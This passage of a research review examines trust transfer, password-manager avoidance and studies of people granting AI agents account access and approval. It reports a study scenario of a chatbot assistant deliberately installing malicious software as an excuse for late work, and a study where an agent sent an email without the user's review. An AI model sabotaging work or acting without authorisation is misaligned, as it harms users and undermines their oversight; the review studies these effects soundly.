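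The difference also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. Participants then rated a mistake as no more likely than they did for a person working alone. Agents that ask users to confirm a purchase offer similar oversight, but by the user rather than a trained official, and confirmation does not protect an open session from theft.

Compared with people who were at ease with new technology, those who were uncomfortable with it generalised more from algorithmic failures relative to human ones. Trust transfer and a general discomfort with technology may therefore reinforce each other. A breach might put off people who were already wary of technology and hardly affect anyone else.

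Longoni and colleagues also asked whether people would apply for benefits if their own state used an algorithm. Those who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing than those who had read about a person's. But the expectation that the state's algorithm would also fail accounted for only about a quarter to a third of this difference. The rest must have had other causes, such as a dislike of having a machine decide.

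Distrust seems to spread after dishonesty as well as after incompetence. In an experiment in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), about 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. Some read that the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for late work. Others read that it installed ordinary software, which gives this study a proper baseline. On a seven-point scale of how likely chatbot assistants in general are to act immorally, the average rose from 2.74 with ordinary software to 3.93 with malicious software. The rise for human assistants, from 2.67 to 3.49, was not reliably different from the rise for chatbots.

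In a follow-up with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants judged AIs and humans in general. The misconduct still lowered their opinion of AIs in general, but no longer of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more similar to each other than humans are. People's fears about an agent in their account are closer to sabotage by an office assistant than to a miscalculated benefit. But the participants were judging morality, and someone can think poorly of chatbots' morals and still use them. It is also unclear whether most people would consider a password manager an AI. If they don't, its failures may not affect their opinion of agents in this way.

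### Carry-over with language models

People now use one AI system for many jobs, so their opinion of it in one job may affect their opinion of it in the next. Biswas and colleagues found that people who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. At that rate, someone who finished the picture questions thinking the AI was right 90% of the time would start the travel task with an estimate about 18 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task thinking it was right 30% of the time.

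Some of this could reflect lasting differences between optimists and pessimists. But the researchers randomized the order of the tasks, and the AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted what people expected in the next, through the opinions they had formed. So some of the effect of experience carried over, though most of it did not. The AI was the same throughout, whereas *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) looked at whether one algorithm's poor performance puts people off unrelated algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues, the study found that it does, apparently because it lowers people's confidence that humans and algorithms can work well together.

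Loss of trust doesn't always change what people do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people react when language models make things up, 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust, but only two people said they used the models less. Some participants didn't know about such errors until the researchers showed them an example, so they had little time to change their habits.

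### Machines and private information

Some people trust machines more than humans with personal data. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* describes a 2019 experiment in which 160 people used either a machine or a human chat agent to find and buy a plane ticket. When the agent asked for a credit card number, participants reported how willing they were to give it.

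People who believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people were more willing to give the number to the machine. S. Shyam Sundar, who ran the study with Jinyoung Kim, suggests that they may assume a machine won't gossip or have unlawful plans for the information. For people without this belief, it made no difference whether the agent was a machine or a human.

This fits the idea that a general disposition links the two decisions. People who think machines are discreet have a reason to use both a password manager and an agent that sceptics lack, even if their opinion of one product doesn't affect their opinion of the other. But the sceptics in the experiment only lacked a preference for the machine over a human and didn't avoid it.

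The comparison with a human also limits how far the result applies to account access. A traveller whose AI agent asks for a login can usually sign in and change the flight themselves, so they might prefer a machine to a human travel agent and still prefer to keep the login private. The participants also reported only their intentions, and a card number exposes less than a login to an account that also holds a passport number and past bookings.

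### Tasks with nothing personal at stake

Participants in Biswas's experiment could earn a bonus of up to 3 pounds over 30 decisions, or about 10 pence per decision. With so little at stake, it makes sense to delegate whenever the AI seems more accurate than oneself. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to an airline account might expect it to get 95% of bookings right and still refuse because of a small chance of losing 2,000 dollars. Laboratory measures of expected accuracy don't capture the fear of such a loss, so they could predict delegation well in the experiment but poorly for an airline account.

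The failures were also mild. Soh and colleagues avoided catastrophic ones so that participants would not distrust the robot completely. The car stopped short of its parking space, for example, or drove off the road and halted. A stolen account is much more serious, so distrust might spread further after a breach than it did in these experiments. But higher stakes could also make people distinguish more carefully between technologies. In the study of language-model errors, 11% of participants said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation, for example when making an important decision. A person with savings at risk has more reason to find out how a password manager differs from an agent than a student watching a robot has to consider how picking up a lemon differs from crossing a room.

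Most of the machines in these experiments gave advice or did a job that the researchers had set. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge both whether it should have acted and whether it did the job correctly. Muir's plant operators and Keller and Rice's drone pilots never had to wonder whether an aid would go beyond its instructions. The office assistant in Manoli's story did misbehave of its own accord, but participants only read about it, and the colleagues it affected were not their own.

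The experiments are therefore better evidence that distrust can spread, and that similarity helps it spread, than of how much it would affect people's willingness to give an agent access to a real account. Researchers could measure this effect better by giving each participant an account with real money, making a password manager fail for half of them, and then having an agent ask everyone for access.

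## Why people stay off password managers

Researchers can use password managers to test the theory outside the laboratory, because people's own accounts are at stake when they decide whether to use one. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which can show that distrust and avoidance are correlated but rarely which one causes the other.

### How many people use one

Estimates of how many people use a password manager range from 6.8% to 94%. In *Why Do People Adopt, or Reject, Smartphone Password Managers?*, Alkaldi and Renaud (2016) analysed 352 responses to an online survey. Sixty-two people (17.6%) said they had a password manager on their phone, but only 24 (6.8%) could name a secure one. Some of the others thought the term meant the screen lock, and two counted their mailbox and notepad. In *Why Users (Don’t) Use Password Managers at a Large Educational Institution*, Mayer, Munyendo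 and colleagues (2022) surveyed 277 students and employees of George Washington University in February 2021 and found that 77% used a password manager. In *Replication*, Charnsethikul, Fattepurkar and colleagues (2026) repeated the survey with 437 people at the University of Southern California in autumn 2025 and found that 94% did.

Some of this rise is probably real, but the surveys also covered different kinds of password manager. Alkaldi and Renaud asked about phone apps and did not accept Chrome as secure, whereas the university surveys included managers built into a browser or operating system. At George Washington, 60% of participants used a browser's manager and 18% used a separate product, compared with 45% who used a separate product at Southern California.

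The form of the question also affects how many people count as users. People at George Washington ticked the methods they used. People at Southern California moved a slider for each method to show what share of their passwords they kept that way, and anything above zero counted as use, so someone with a single password saved in Chrome was a user. This difference probably also explains why 75% at Southern California said they relied on resetting forgotten passwords, compared with 10% at George Washington.

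Both surveys probably also attracted people interested in the subject. The invitation at George Washington announced a study of password managers, and only 14% of those invited took part. Charnsethikul and colleagues also excluded 31 people who contradicted themselves about whether they used one. This removes careless answers, but also people who really don't know whether they use one.

Many people are wrong about whether they use a password manager. Mayer and colleagues asked participants whether they used one, then asked again after explaining what a password manager is. After the explanation, 23 people (8%) realised that they had been using their browser's manager, and 16 (6%) realised that they had not. For *The more accounts I use, the less I have to think*, Arias Cabarcos and Mayer (2025) wanted only people who had never used a password manager. Of the 62 who said they never had and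 started the first questionnaire, 37 remained after a second check. Most of those who failed the check kept passwords in a browser.

A study comparing "users" and "non-users" in their willingness to give agents access would put many of these people in the wrong group.

### What non-users say

*An investigation into users' considerations towards using password managers* (Fagan, Albayram and colleagues, 2017) compared 137 people who had used a password manager with 111 who knew what one was but had never used it. Asked why, 46% of the non-users raised security concerns, such as the danger of keeping every password in one place, and 42% saw no need for a password manager. Lack of time or motivation (11%) and inconvenience (9%) were much less common reasons. By contrast, 80% of users' comments mentioned convenience and only 25% mentioned security.

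Both groups also rated 45 emotions. Users rated how they felt when using their password manager, and non-users how they imagined they would feel. Non-users expected to feel more suspicious than users did, averaging 2.80 out of 5 against 2.39. But only four of the 45 emotions differed reliably between the groups, and chance alone would produce about two. The trust ratings are better evidence. For "I trust password managers", users averaged 3.77 out of 5 and non-users 3.05, which is close to the midpoint and suggests that non-users were, on average, undecided about password managers rather than hostile to them.

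Later studies found the same two main reasons, in varying proportions.

| Study | Non-users | Form of answer | Distrust or security concerns | No need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan and colleagues | 111 | Own words | 46% | 42% |
| Mayer and colleagues | 65 | Own words | 37% | 28% |
| Arias Cabarcos and Mayer | 37 | Share of reasons given | 24% | 35% |
| Charnsethikul and colleagues | 27 | Agree or disagree | 71% distrust the company; 60% fear security risks | 78% prefer to memorise; 48% have few passwords |

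The high figures in the last row don't show that distrust has doubled. People who write their own answer usually mention only a reason or two, but the non-users at Southern California could agree with all seven reasons on a list. There were only 27 of them, so each person accounts for almost four percentage points.

Many people who see no need for a password manager are confident in what they already do. One of Mayer's participants wrote, "I trust my current method and don't need a change". Some of Alkaldi and Renaud's respondents enjoyed the challenge of remembering their passwords. Others used one password for everything and considered that secure. These people may have no opinion of password managers. Their reasons fit the theory's prediction that self-confidence keeps people from using automation.

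Price doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The University of Southern California offers 1Password free to students and employees, but only 35% of participants knew this and 15% used it. Of those who didn't use it, 74% were happy with their current approach, 67% feared losing access when they left the university, and 51% expected switching to be difficult. Distrust was not among the reasons they could choose, so its part in these decisions is unknown. At George Washington University, 66% of participants had said they would be at least slightly likely to accept a hypothetical offer of a free password manager. The two universities differ in other ways, but the gap between 66% and 15% is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people what they would let an AI agent do.

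### Three kinds of distrust

Lee and See's three grounds for trust help separate the worries that surveys group together as distrust or security concerns. One ground is performance, or whether the software will do its job. Some of Alkaldi and Renaud's respondents thought that no software could keep hackers out, and some app reviewers complained that password managers slowed their phones or drained the battery. In Arias Cabarcos and Mayer's study, one person found an unexplained error message "very scary" in software meant to protect important passwords.

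Objections to process are about how password managers work. One respondent to Alkaldi and Renaud's survey understood the design but disliked the "risk of keeping all eggs in one basket". Another didn't understand it well enough to judge, and wanted to know how the software handled passwords and whether it kept them in America.

Some people avoid password managers because they distrust the maker's motives. One respondent believed that American companies had made these apps to trick people into handing over their passwords. Another did not trust the software "not to collect my passwords for itself". Some said they might use a password manager from Apple or Google, so they distrusted unfamiliar companies rather than password managers as such.

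Few surveys count distrust of the company separately from fear of security risks. At Southern California, distrust was more common among non-users, but by only about three people.

Someone who worries that one breach could expose all their accounts might refuse an agent that works in a browser signed in to many of them, but accept an agent that has only a token for one airline account. Someone who trusts only Google might use its password manager and its agent, but refuse those from other companies.

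Lack of understanding is harder to separate from distrust. Fagan and colleagues suggest that non-users are suspicious because they misunderstand the technology. Non-users agreed less than users that they understood why password managers are secure (an average of 3.05 compared with 3.78). But agreeing with that statement means accepting that password managers are secure, so a well-informed sceptic would disagree with it too. On a more neutral statement, about understanding the theory behind password managers, non-users averaged 3.89 and users 4.14, and the difference was not quite statistically reliable.

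### Ease of use or trust

Researchers disagree about how much trust matters. In *Password Managers* (2020), Alodhyani, Theodorakopoulos and Reinecke concluded that people avoid these tools mainly because of a lack of trust and transparency, and that usability is not a major problem. Mayer and colleagues concluded that ease of use matters most.

Mayer and colleagues found that the odds of using a password manager were 14.5 times as high among people who agreed that password managers are easy to use, holding the other attitudes in the analysis constant. Suppose 60% of the people who don't find them easy use one, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by 14.5 gives odds of about 22 to 1, or 96%, so people who find them easy would be 1.6 times as likely to use one, not 14.5 times.

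The odds were 2.3 times as high for trust, but the margin of error ran from 0.8 to 7, so the result is consistent with either no effect or a large one. Yet lack of trust was the most common reason non-users in the same study gave, mentioned by 24 of 65.

These results are compatible, partly because many users have doubts too. When Mayer and colleagues asked users what they liked least about password managers, 38% chose security concerns, far more than chose any other answer. If users and non-users share a worry, it won't distinguish the two groups well, even if it keeps some people away.

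The analysis included trust alongside closely related attitudes, such as whether people think password managers make accounts safer and whether they know how password managers work. Someone who thinks a product is secure will usually trust it, so the effects of those two beliefs are hard to separate. People who knew how password managers work had about three times the odds of using one, and this link was detectable even with the other attitudes included.

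Using a password manager may also make people find it easy. People who have never tried one have little basis for an opinion, and Mayer and colleagues counted "neither agree nor disagree" as disagreement. This put non-users without an opinion in the group that did not find password managers easy, which may have inflated the figure of 14.5. Fagan and colleagues compared average ratings instead, and found a larger difference between users and non-users in trust (0.72 points out of 5) than in ease of use (0.32 points).

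Finally, most users in Mayer's study had a browser's manager, which people can start using without thinking about trust. Different attitudes stood out for separate products. People who thought password managers were secure had more than twelve times the odds of using a separate one, and those who felt they knew how password managers work had almost five times the odds. Pearman and colleagues found a similar pattern in interviews with 30 people in 2019. According to Mayer and colleagues, convenience drew those people to built-in managers and security drew them to separate ones.

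Charnsethikul and colleagues also found a link with ease of use, but it was smaller, with odds 3.5 times as high. Their study compared only 27 non-users with 410 users, so it had little chance of detecting a moderate effect of trust.

The evidence that usability is unimportant is weaker. Alodhyani and colleagues surveyed 247 people and had another 30 try LastPass, a popular standalone password manager. Of the 30, 63% were satisfied with it, but only 40% found password managers easy to use. 43% thought it would be difficult to recover their account if they forgot the master password, which opens all the others. The researchers supplied all the accounts and passwords for the test, so nobody had to trust LastPass with their own.

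Ease of use therefore seems to explain much of the use of built-in managers, while beliefs about security matter more when people deliberately choose one. Agents may follow the same pattern. Trust should matter when someone decides to install a separate agent and connect it to a bank. If an agent comes with the browser and works in accounts that are already open, people could start using it without ever considering whether they trust it.

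### Passwords that users hold back

Many people who distrust password managers use them anyway, but not for everything. *Would You Give the Same Priority to the Bank and a Game?* (Klivan, Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 279 password manager users, about half with built-in managers and half with separate ones. Only 47% stored all their private passwords. Of the 148 who did not, 78 (53%) gave distrust as a reason, and 68 (46%) said they stored only the passwords they considered a priority.

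Some people were testing the software before relying on it. About 10% of Klivan's participants started with their least important or least used accounts, and one said they "wanted to get used to the tool" before adding anything important. Another 29% started with their most important or most used accounts, mostly to save time.

People seem most reluctant to store bank passwords. In Arias Cabarcos and Mayer's study, beginners left out bank accounts more often than any other kind. They feared data breaches, felt that financial passwords should not be saved anywhere, or weren't sure they trusted the software. Nobody stored a bank password at first, though three people did in the second week. Several users in Fagan's study also said they did not trust their password manager with sensitive accounts.

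People who trust a password manager with some passwords but not others show a kind of what Lee and See call functional specificity. Asking people only whether they use a password manager doesn't reveal this. Someone who saves forty shopping passwords but memorizes their bank password counts as a user, even though they distrust the software where a mistake would do the most harm. Researchers would learn more by asking which passwords people leave out and why, and then whether they would let an agent into the same accounts.

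Klivan's participants also disagreed about how much the software should do by itself. About 15% wanted more automation, such as automatic password changes, and 14% wanted it to find their existing accounts by searching their browsing history or email. But 6% worried that it collected too much data or acted without their knowledge. The same worry applies more strongly to an agent that works inside accounts.

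### A month with a password manager

Lee and See's theory predicts that people who avoid automation miss the experience that might lead them to trust it. Arias Cabarcos and Mayer gave 37 beginners in Germany that experience through a free three-month subscription to 1Password. They questioned the participants every week for a month and contacted them again when the subscription ended. All the participants were under 35, and most had a background in IT.

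The share of participants who trusted the software rose from 69.7% after the first week to 78.3% later in the month. Four people came to trust it, and nobody stopped trusting it. The rise could easily be chance, because if people were equally likely to change their minds in either direction, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight. The study also had no comparison group without a password manager.

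Only 19 of the 33 participants who answered after the first week completed the month. Those who left had rated the software's usability at 59 out of 100 after the first week, compared with 72 for those who stayed. Distrust does not seem to be why they left. The percentages match 23 of 33 people trusting the software at first and 18 of the 23 still taking part in the third week. If the four who changed their minds were among those 18, nine of the ten people who had left by then had trusted it at first.

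Participants who came to trust the software gave reasons such as "nothing bad happened" and "seems to work fine", or said they had read reviews. But a month without trouble is weak evidence that a serious breach is unlikely. Others trusted it from the start because well-known research institutions were running the study. This was the most common reason for trust, with 28% of mentions, which suggests that a recommendation can make up for a lack of experience. People who find 1Password on their own may therefore start with less trust than these participants did.

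More trust did not lead to much more use. Of the 19 who finished the month, three said they would continue with 1Password, two said they would not use a password manager, and most of the rest were undecided. Three months after the start, two were using 1Password and one was using Apple's iCloud. Cost and infrequent use put some of the others off. During the month, five people kept using the software without trusting it, perhaps because they were in a paid study.

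This suggests that a free trial of an AI agent could make some people trust it more without making them regular users. The study did not measure whether participants' opinions of other software changed, so it provides no evidence that trust in one product carries over to another.

### Whether the distrust is mistaken

A password manager keeps passwords in an encrypted file, usually called a vault, which the user's master password unlocks. In the usual design, the company stores only the encrypted vault, so neither its employees nor a thief can read the passwords without the master password. One of Klivan and colleagues' participants thought the software's owner could easily look inside. The usual design is meant to prevent this, but ordinary users can't check whether a company has followed it.

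The best-known test of this design came in 2022, when attackers stole copies of customers' vaults from LastPass. A thief with a copy can keep guessing the master password on their own computers without being locked out. To slow this down, password managers run the master password through a calculation many thousands of times before it opens the vault, and the thief must repeat them all for every guess. Klivan and colleagues report that critics accused LastPass of not enforcing long master passwords and of leaving some older accounts with too few repetitions.

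The company's settings matter, but the choice of master password matters far more. Suppose a thief's computers can do a billion repetitions per second. If a vault requires 100,000 repetitions for each guess, the thief can try the ten million most common master passwords in about 17 minutes. If an older vault requires only 5,000, the same search takes 50 seconds. But if the master password is twelve random lower-case letters, trying every possibility would take about 15,000 years, even on the older vault.

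Many people choose their master password badly. When Arias Cabarcos and Mayer asked beginners how they had created theirs, 44% of the answers involved personal details or some or all of an existing password. Companies don't always prevent this. Alodhyani and colleagues found that Keeper, another password manager, accepted "123456". Someone who knows they would choose a weak master password therefore has a good reason to worry about a stolen vault, although a better master password would remove much of the risk.

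The damage from such a theft is also hard to undo. Changing the master password afterwards protects the current vault, but the stolen copy still opens with the old one. The only remedy is to change every password in the stolen copy, and most of Klivan's participants had not updated all their passwords when they first set up their password manager.

Klivan and colleagues think the breaches at LastPass and Norton probably contributed to the distrust they found. But the breaches can't have created it, because people worried about stolen vaults well before the LastPass theft. Fagan and colleagues found security concerns among 46% of non-users in 2017, and in Mayer's 2021 survey, lack of trust was already the most common reason for not using a password manager.

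Security researchers had found other weaknesses by then. Arias Cabarcos and Mayer describe a 2014 study by Li and colleagues that found flaws in web-based password managers that let attackers learn any stored password. Oesch and colleagues later reproduced some of these problems, including unencrypted information. These findings justify some caution about particular products, but they don't show how often criminals exploit the flaws.

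Whether avoiding password managers is a mistake depends on what people do instead. Suppose someone uses the same password for 30 accounts, and each site has a 1% chance per year of leaking it. If the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one site leaks it within a year is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Any such leak could expose all 30 accounts. If each site had a different random password, a leak at one would expose only that account.

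Account theft is common enough to make this a practical concern. In Consumer Reports' *Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), based on a survey of 4,682 American adults, about three in ten said that someone had taken over at least one of their online accounts. The survey does not show how many of these takeovers began with a reused password.

A password manager reduces the risk only if people use it to replace their old passwords, and most don't. In Mayer and colleagues' survey, 84% of people with a browser's built-in manager reused passwords, compared with 47% of those with a separate product. Only 20% of users let the software create their passwords. Among the beginners who finished the month with 1Password, almost 80% still had warnings about weak or reused passwords, and nobody had changed a password in response. People who avoid a password manager out of distrust may lose less security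 than experts assume, because many of them would have kept their old passwords anyway.

Distrust of password managers is probably a mistake for someone who reuses a few passwords and would be willing to replace them. It is much less clearly a mistake for someone who keeps a different strong password for every account in a notebook at home. That person loses some convenience and some protection against fake login pages, but no thief can copy the notebook over the internet. People who store every password except their bank password in a manager may also be choosing sensibly, as long as that password is strong and they use it nowhere else. None of these surveys recorded enough about people's habits to count how many non-users belong in each group.

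## Studies of people working with AI agents

An agent acts inside the account, so people may have reasons to refuse it that don't apply to a password manager. Researchers have watched people use agents, interviewed them, and asked them to decide case by case what an agent may know or do. Few of these studies involved a real login, so most of the evidence about account access is indirect.

### Refusal and confusion at the login

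Shome and colleagues watched 31 beginners, most of whom often used chatbots, work with an AI agent in one-hour video sessions. Each participant used Operator, an early OpenAI agent, or Manus, a rival product, and thought aloud while the agent worked. Each did two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development.

Several participants did not trust the agent with some or all of the work. They worried about invented facts, how it handled passwords, and giving up decisions they preferred to make themselves. The participant who didn't want to give an agent their Google account information had a similar concern, but it isn't clear exactly what it was. This person may have objected to the agent working inside the account after they had signed in by hand, or may have thought that signing in by hand would give the agent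 the password.

The confusion arose when people asked Operator to make slides. It couldn't do this by itself, so it repeatedly asked them to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides. The participant who thought the agent was handing the job back had expected to see an outline and some designs first, and complained, "You have not even given me anything yet." The complaint reflects a misunderstanding, and perhaps also a feeling that the agent hadn't yet done enough to justify signing in, rather than a fear that it would misuse the account.

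Participants rated Operator's usability at 70 out of 100 for slides and 89 for holiday planning. Manus, which could make slides without Google's software, scored 91 for slides. The sign-in requests were only one reason for the difference. Operator also froze on presentation websites. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into a failure, and many struggled to tell what had gone wrong. Some blamed the security settings on their own computers.

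A frozen page, like distrust or misunderstanding, may keep someone from completing a sign-in. Researchers could separate refusal from confusion by explaining what the sign-in allows and then asking again, much as Mayer and colleagues did with password managers. Anyone who then signs in was probably confused before, and the rest have some other objection. Shome and colleagues didn't take this step, and they didn't count refusals or measure trust on a scale. Their observations fit the prediction that distrust makes people hold back access, but also suggest that misunderstanding can stop people from signing in before they consider whether to trust the agent.

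People who already use agents also worry about logins. For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Chinese users of agents such as Manus and Operator, 14 of them men. Many worried that an agent could easily pick up their accounts and passwords from the screen during a login. One imagined an attacker taking control of the browser and using it to get into their email.

These fears affected how people used agents more than whether they used them. Participants described opening private browsing windows, listing the apps an agent could use, and keeping it on a separate home computer. A private window normally starts without the user's signed-in sessions, so a person can use an agent regularly in one and still deny it access to their accounts. Perceived risk explains these precautions best. The framework's prediction held in that distrust limited access, but the interviewers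 spoke only to people who used agents, so they missed anyone whose distrust had kept them from using one.

The interviews also contain a hint of trust transfer. Participants said their distrust came partly from companies' reputations, public events and their own experience. The interviewers report that people who had seen similar software fail to protect privacy considered agents particularly risky, but they cite only one participant for this and don't name the software. One person's own account of why they distrust agents is much weaker evidence than an experiment that makes one product fail and then measures trust in another.

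The same researchers built an add-on that hides private details on a web page from the agent and asks the user before revealing the most sensitive ones. Fourteen people who tried it perceived less risk to their privacy with it than without it. In a separate technical test, the add-on detected private details with only 75% accuracy on average. Being offered a control may therefore make people more willing to give an agent access, even if the control works imperfectly.

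### Permission to use personal data

The most detailed evidence on case-by-case permission concerns personal data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 205 people in the United States a series of short imagined scenarios in which they trained a futuristic personal assistant. The assistant might, for example, request a passport number to book a flight. For each item of data, participants chose whether to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. They answered 20 such questions, and in five of them the assistant also requested something the task did not need.

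The study tested data sharing with an imaginary assistant, and nobody signed in to anything. The items included account passwords, but sharing one with the assistant is like typing it into a chat. Someone could refuse to do that and still be happy to sign in by hand or approve a login filled in by a password manager.

Participants shared too much far more often than they shared too little, although most made both mistakes at least once: about 97% shared something unnecessary and 91% withheld something necessary. Nobody made the right choice for every item, and only 19% did so for at least 90% of items. They made these mistakes even though every question carried a warning that the assistant might collect too much, and the researchers had first asked about privacy to put people on their guard.

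Wu and colleagues use "too little" to mean that someone withheld data the task required. This isn't necessarily under-delegation, since a parent who won't give an assistant their child's name may be making a sensible choice. Wu and colleagues point out that a made-up name would sometimes work as well.

People were more cautious with sensitive data. They withheld a child's name 65% of the time, work information 57%, passport information 54% and a Social Security number 46%, whereas they made the right choice about meeting details 98% of the time. They disagreed about account credentials as much as about any other item. If sharing counts as 1 and withholding as 0, the standard deviation of 0.498 means that about 55% chose one way and 45% the other.

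Many people wanted to keep deciding for themselves. On average, participants chose "always share" for 34% of items and "never share" for 11%, so for more than half they told the assistant to ask again next time. With a banking tool, the most common choice was to share the data once (51%). A password manager that fills in a login only after the user approves each use offers similar control.

People were more careful when the assistant mistakenly asked for data it didn't need. The share of participants who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% when it asked only for necessary data to 79% when it also asked for unnecessary data. The share who chose "always share" at least once fell from 83% to 74%, although the paper elsewhere gives a figure of 95% for what seems to be the same measure. Part of this fall may come from the study's design, since the assistant made mistakes in only five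 questions, which gave people fewer chances to choose "always share". The rise in "never share" is more convincing because it happened despite fewer chances to choose it.

In some questions, participants first said which data they thought the task required. The percentage who then shared each kind of data depended heavily on these answers.

| | People thought the task needed it | People thought the task didn't need it |
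|---|---|---|
| The task needed the data | 89% | 67% |
| The task didn't need the data | 78% | 38% |

People who wrongly thought the task needed a piece of data were about twice as likely to share it as people who recognised that it didn't. This misunderstanding may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may also be better at spotting unnecessary requests. Even when people considered the data unnecessary, they shared it over a third of the time.

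Participants who trusted AI tools more were somewhat more likely to choose "always share", but Wu and colleagues found no strong effect of trust on permissions overall. People familiar with AI shared more, and those who cared most about privacy withheld more. The sensitivity of the data and people's understanding of the task therefore explain these choices better than trust does, and the study only weakly supports the framework's prediction. However, it was a limited test, because it asked about trust in AI tools in general, while the framework concerns trust in the particular system that requests access.

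Low trust may also lead people to share some kinds of data but not others. Wu and colleagues examined the ten people whose choices varied most within a single area, such as finance. Eight of them had low to moderate trust in AI, though seven used it frequently. They often refused to share bank account numbers and online credentials but agreed to share their tax filing status or savings goals, a difference that an average across all items would hide.

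### Predicting later choices from earlier ones

Wu and colleagues also trained a model to predict people's choices from their earlier choices and those of similar people. Its predictions were right 85% of the time. Among the roughly one quarter of predictions with the highest confidence, 94% were right.

These figures are less impressive when compared with a simple guess. The researchers tested the model only on firm choices, "always share" and "never share", and 5,244 of the 7,563 firm choices were to share, so guessing "share" every time would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of a person's earlier choices, the model used facts such as age, education, experience with AI, trust in AI and concern about privacy, and was right only 67% of the time. It was still useful because it identified about 69% of the refusals, while always guessing "share" would have identified none. But the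 model also had information about which data the assistant wanted, so it's unclear how much the personal details helped.

Accuracy rose to 78% when the model used a person's choices from one to four questions. People's earlier choices were thus a much better guide than their descriptions of themselves. This suggests that researchers studying account access should ask people which sites they have already connected to other software, or which passwords they keep out of their password manager, as well as how much they trust AI.

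The model was least accurate at predicting choices about some of the most sensitive data. It correctly predicted choices about payment details only 59% of the time, mostly because it predicted that people would refuse when they would have agreed. A person's past choices about sharing music preferences or meeting times may be a weak predictor of whether they would give an agent access to a bank account.

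### Approval before the agent acts

An agent with access to an account can also act on what it finds there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Matters*, studied this by dividing 450 people among nine versions of an agent. The agent spoke for each person in a text chat with two simulated colleagues or relatives. Beforehand, participants gave the researchers three true facts that were useful for the conversation and three that they didn't want the others to know, but nobody gave the agent a login.

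Some versions of the agent could use everything the person had provided, others only the facts that weren't private, and others no personal information. The versions also differed in whether the agent sent every message without approval, needed approval for every message, or needed it only when it detected something sensitive.

Among people who approved every message, those whose agent left out private facts trusted it 0.88 points more, out of 7, than those whose agent used everything. They were also 1.10 points more willing to use it and 1.39 points less concerned about privacy. When the agent had the private facts, people trusted it 0.49 points more if it asked only about sensitive messages than if it asked about all of them. Trust did not reliably differ between agents that sent everything automatically and agents that asked every time.

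People's trust in the agent therefore did not simply rise with the control they had. Perceived usefulness best predicted their willingness to use it. Each extra point of usefulness on a five-point scale was associated with 1.29 more points of willingness, compared with 0.44 for each extra point of perceived control. People who noticed sensitive information in the messages were 0.42 points less willing than others. The researchers did not assign these perceptions at random, so other differences between people may partly explain these links.

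The results fit the framework's prediction, since the versions that raised trust most also tended to raise willingness. But the researchers measured both after the chat and treated both as outcomes, so they did not test whether trust made people more willing. Everyone had also shared their private facts before meeting the agent, so we can't learn from the experiment who would have refused to share them.

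*Assistant or Actor?* found that participants wanted much more control when an AI agent sent an email for them than when it did other tasks. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five tasks with made-up documents and a test email account. Their trust in the agent averaged 3.10 out of 5 when it wrote and sent an email to a professor, and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other tasks, such as finding a payment deadline or planning a schedule. Their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for the others.

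All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without checking with them. One had told it to send the email and still thought it should have waited for a review. The researchers call this delegation regret: people accept that the agent did the job competently but regret that it acted without their authorisation. Students also rated the agent least successful on the email task, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, so weaker writing may account for some of the lost trust. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and the version of OpenClaw they used did not show emails for approval.

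High stakes alone did not lower trust in this way. When the agent checked which version of an assignment to hand in, trust averaged 3.80 and few students wanted it to ask first. A mistake could have lowered their marks, but they could check the file before submitting it. The equivalent for an airline account would be an agent that finds a better flight and leaves the traveller to book it.

The wish to control final actions therefore best explains these answers. The students' trust also varied by function, as Lee and See's theory allows. But the students worked with a test account the researchers had set up, so they never decided whether to grant access. When asked about their real personal accounts, they tended to agree that they would hesitate (3.85 out of 5), though their answers varied widely. They agreed more strongly that they would use such an agent in future with the right safeguards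 (4.45).

Showing people an agent's plan in advance is one possible safeguard. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The agent could work well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary, so plan quality and user involvement explain the results better than trust alone.

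The researchers also report that users "can easily mistrust" agents whose plans seem plausible. *Assistant or Actor?* takes this to mean that people come to distrust an agent when its plausible plan contains subtle errors. The phrase could also mean that people trust such an agent when they shouldn't, which fits the word "plausible" better. A convincing plan could then lead someone to approve a payment they should have questioned. That reading fits the framework's focus on poorly calibrated trust, but it doesn't establish that people who trust an agent more will give it access to their accounts.

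### Differences between people and between tasks

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, found no sign that undergraduates delegated reading to an AI assistant more readily than deleting, as they would if they protected themselves by withholding risky jobs. The 73 participants managed posts and user accounts on a website built for the experiment. Some had only the ordinary pages, some also had an assistant they could use as they liked, and the rest were told to use the assistant as much as possible. Those with an assistant sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion and 0.39 per reading task, and the small differences between kinds of task could easily have been due to chance.

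Differences between participants were much larger and accounted for about half of the variation in how many messages people sent. Some used the assistant for many of the 16 tasks and others hardly used it, even among those told to rely on it.

The two studies measured different things, so this result may not conflict with the students' strong feelings about the email. Deleting a post from an experimental website harms nobody, whereas an email to a professor is at least meant to reach a real person. Dizon and colleagues also counted messages, and someone might send several about one deletion because they were being careful.

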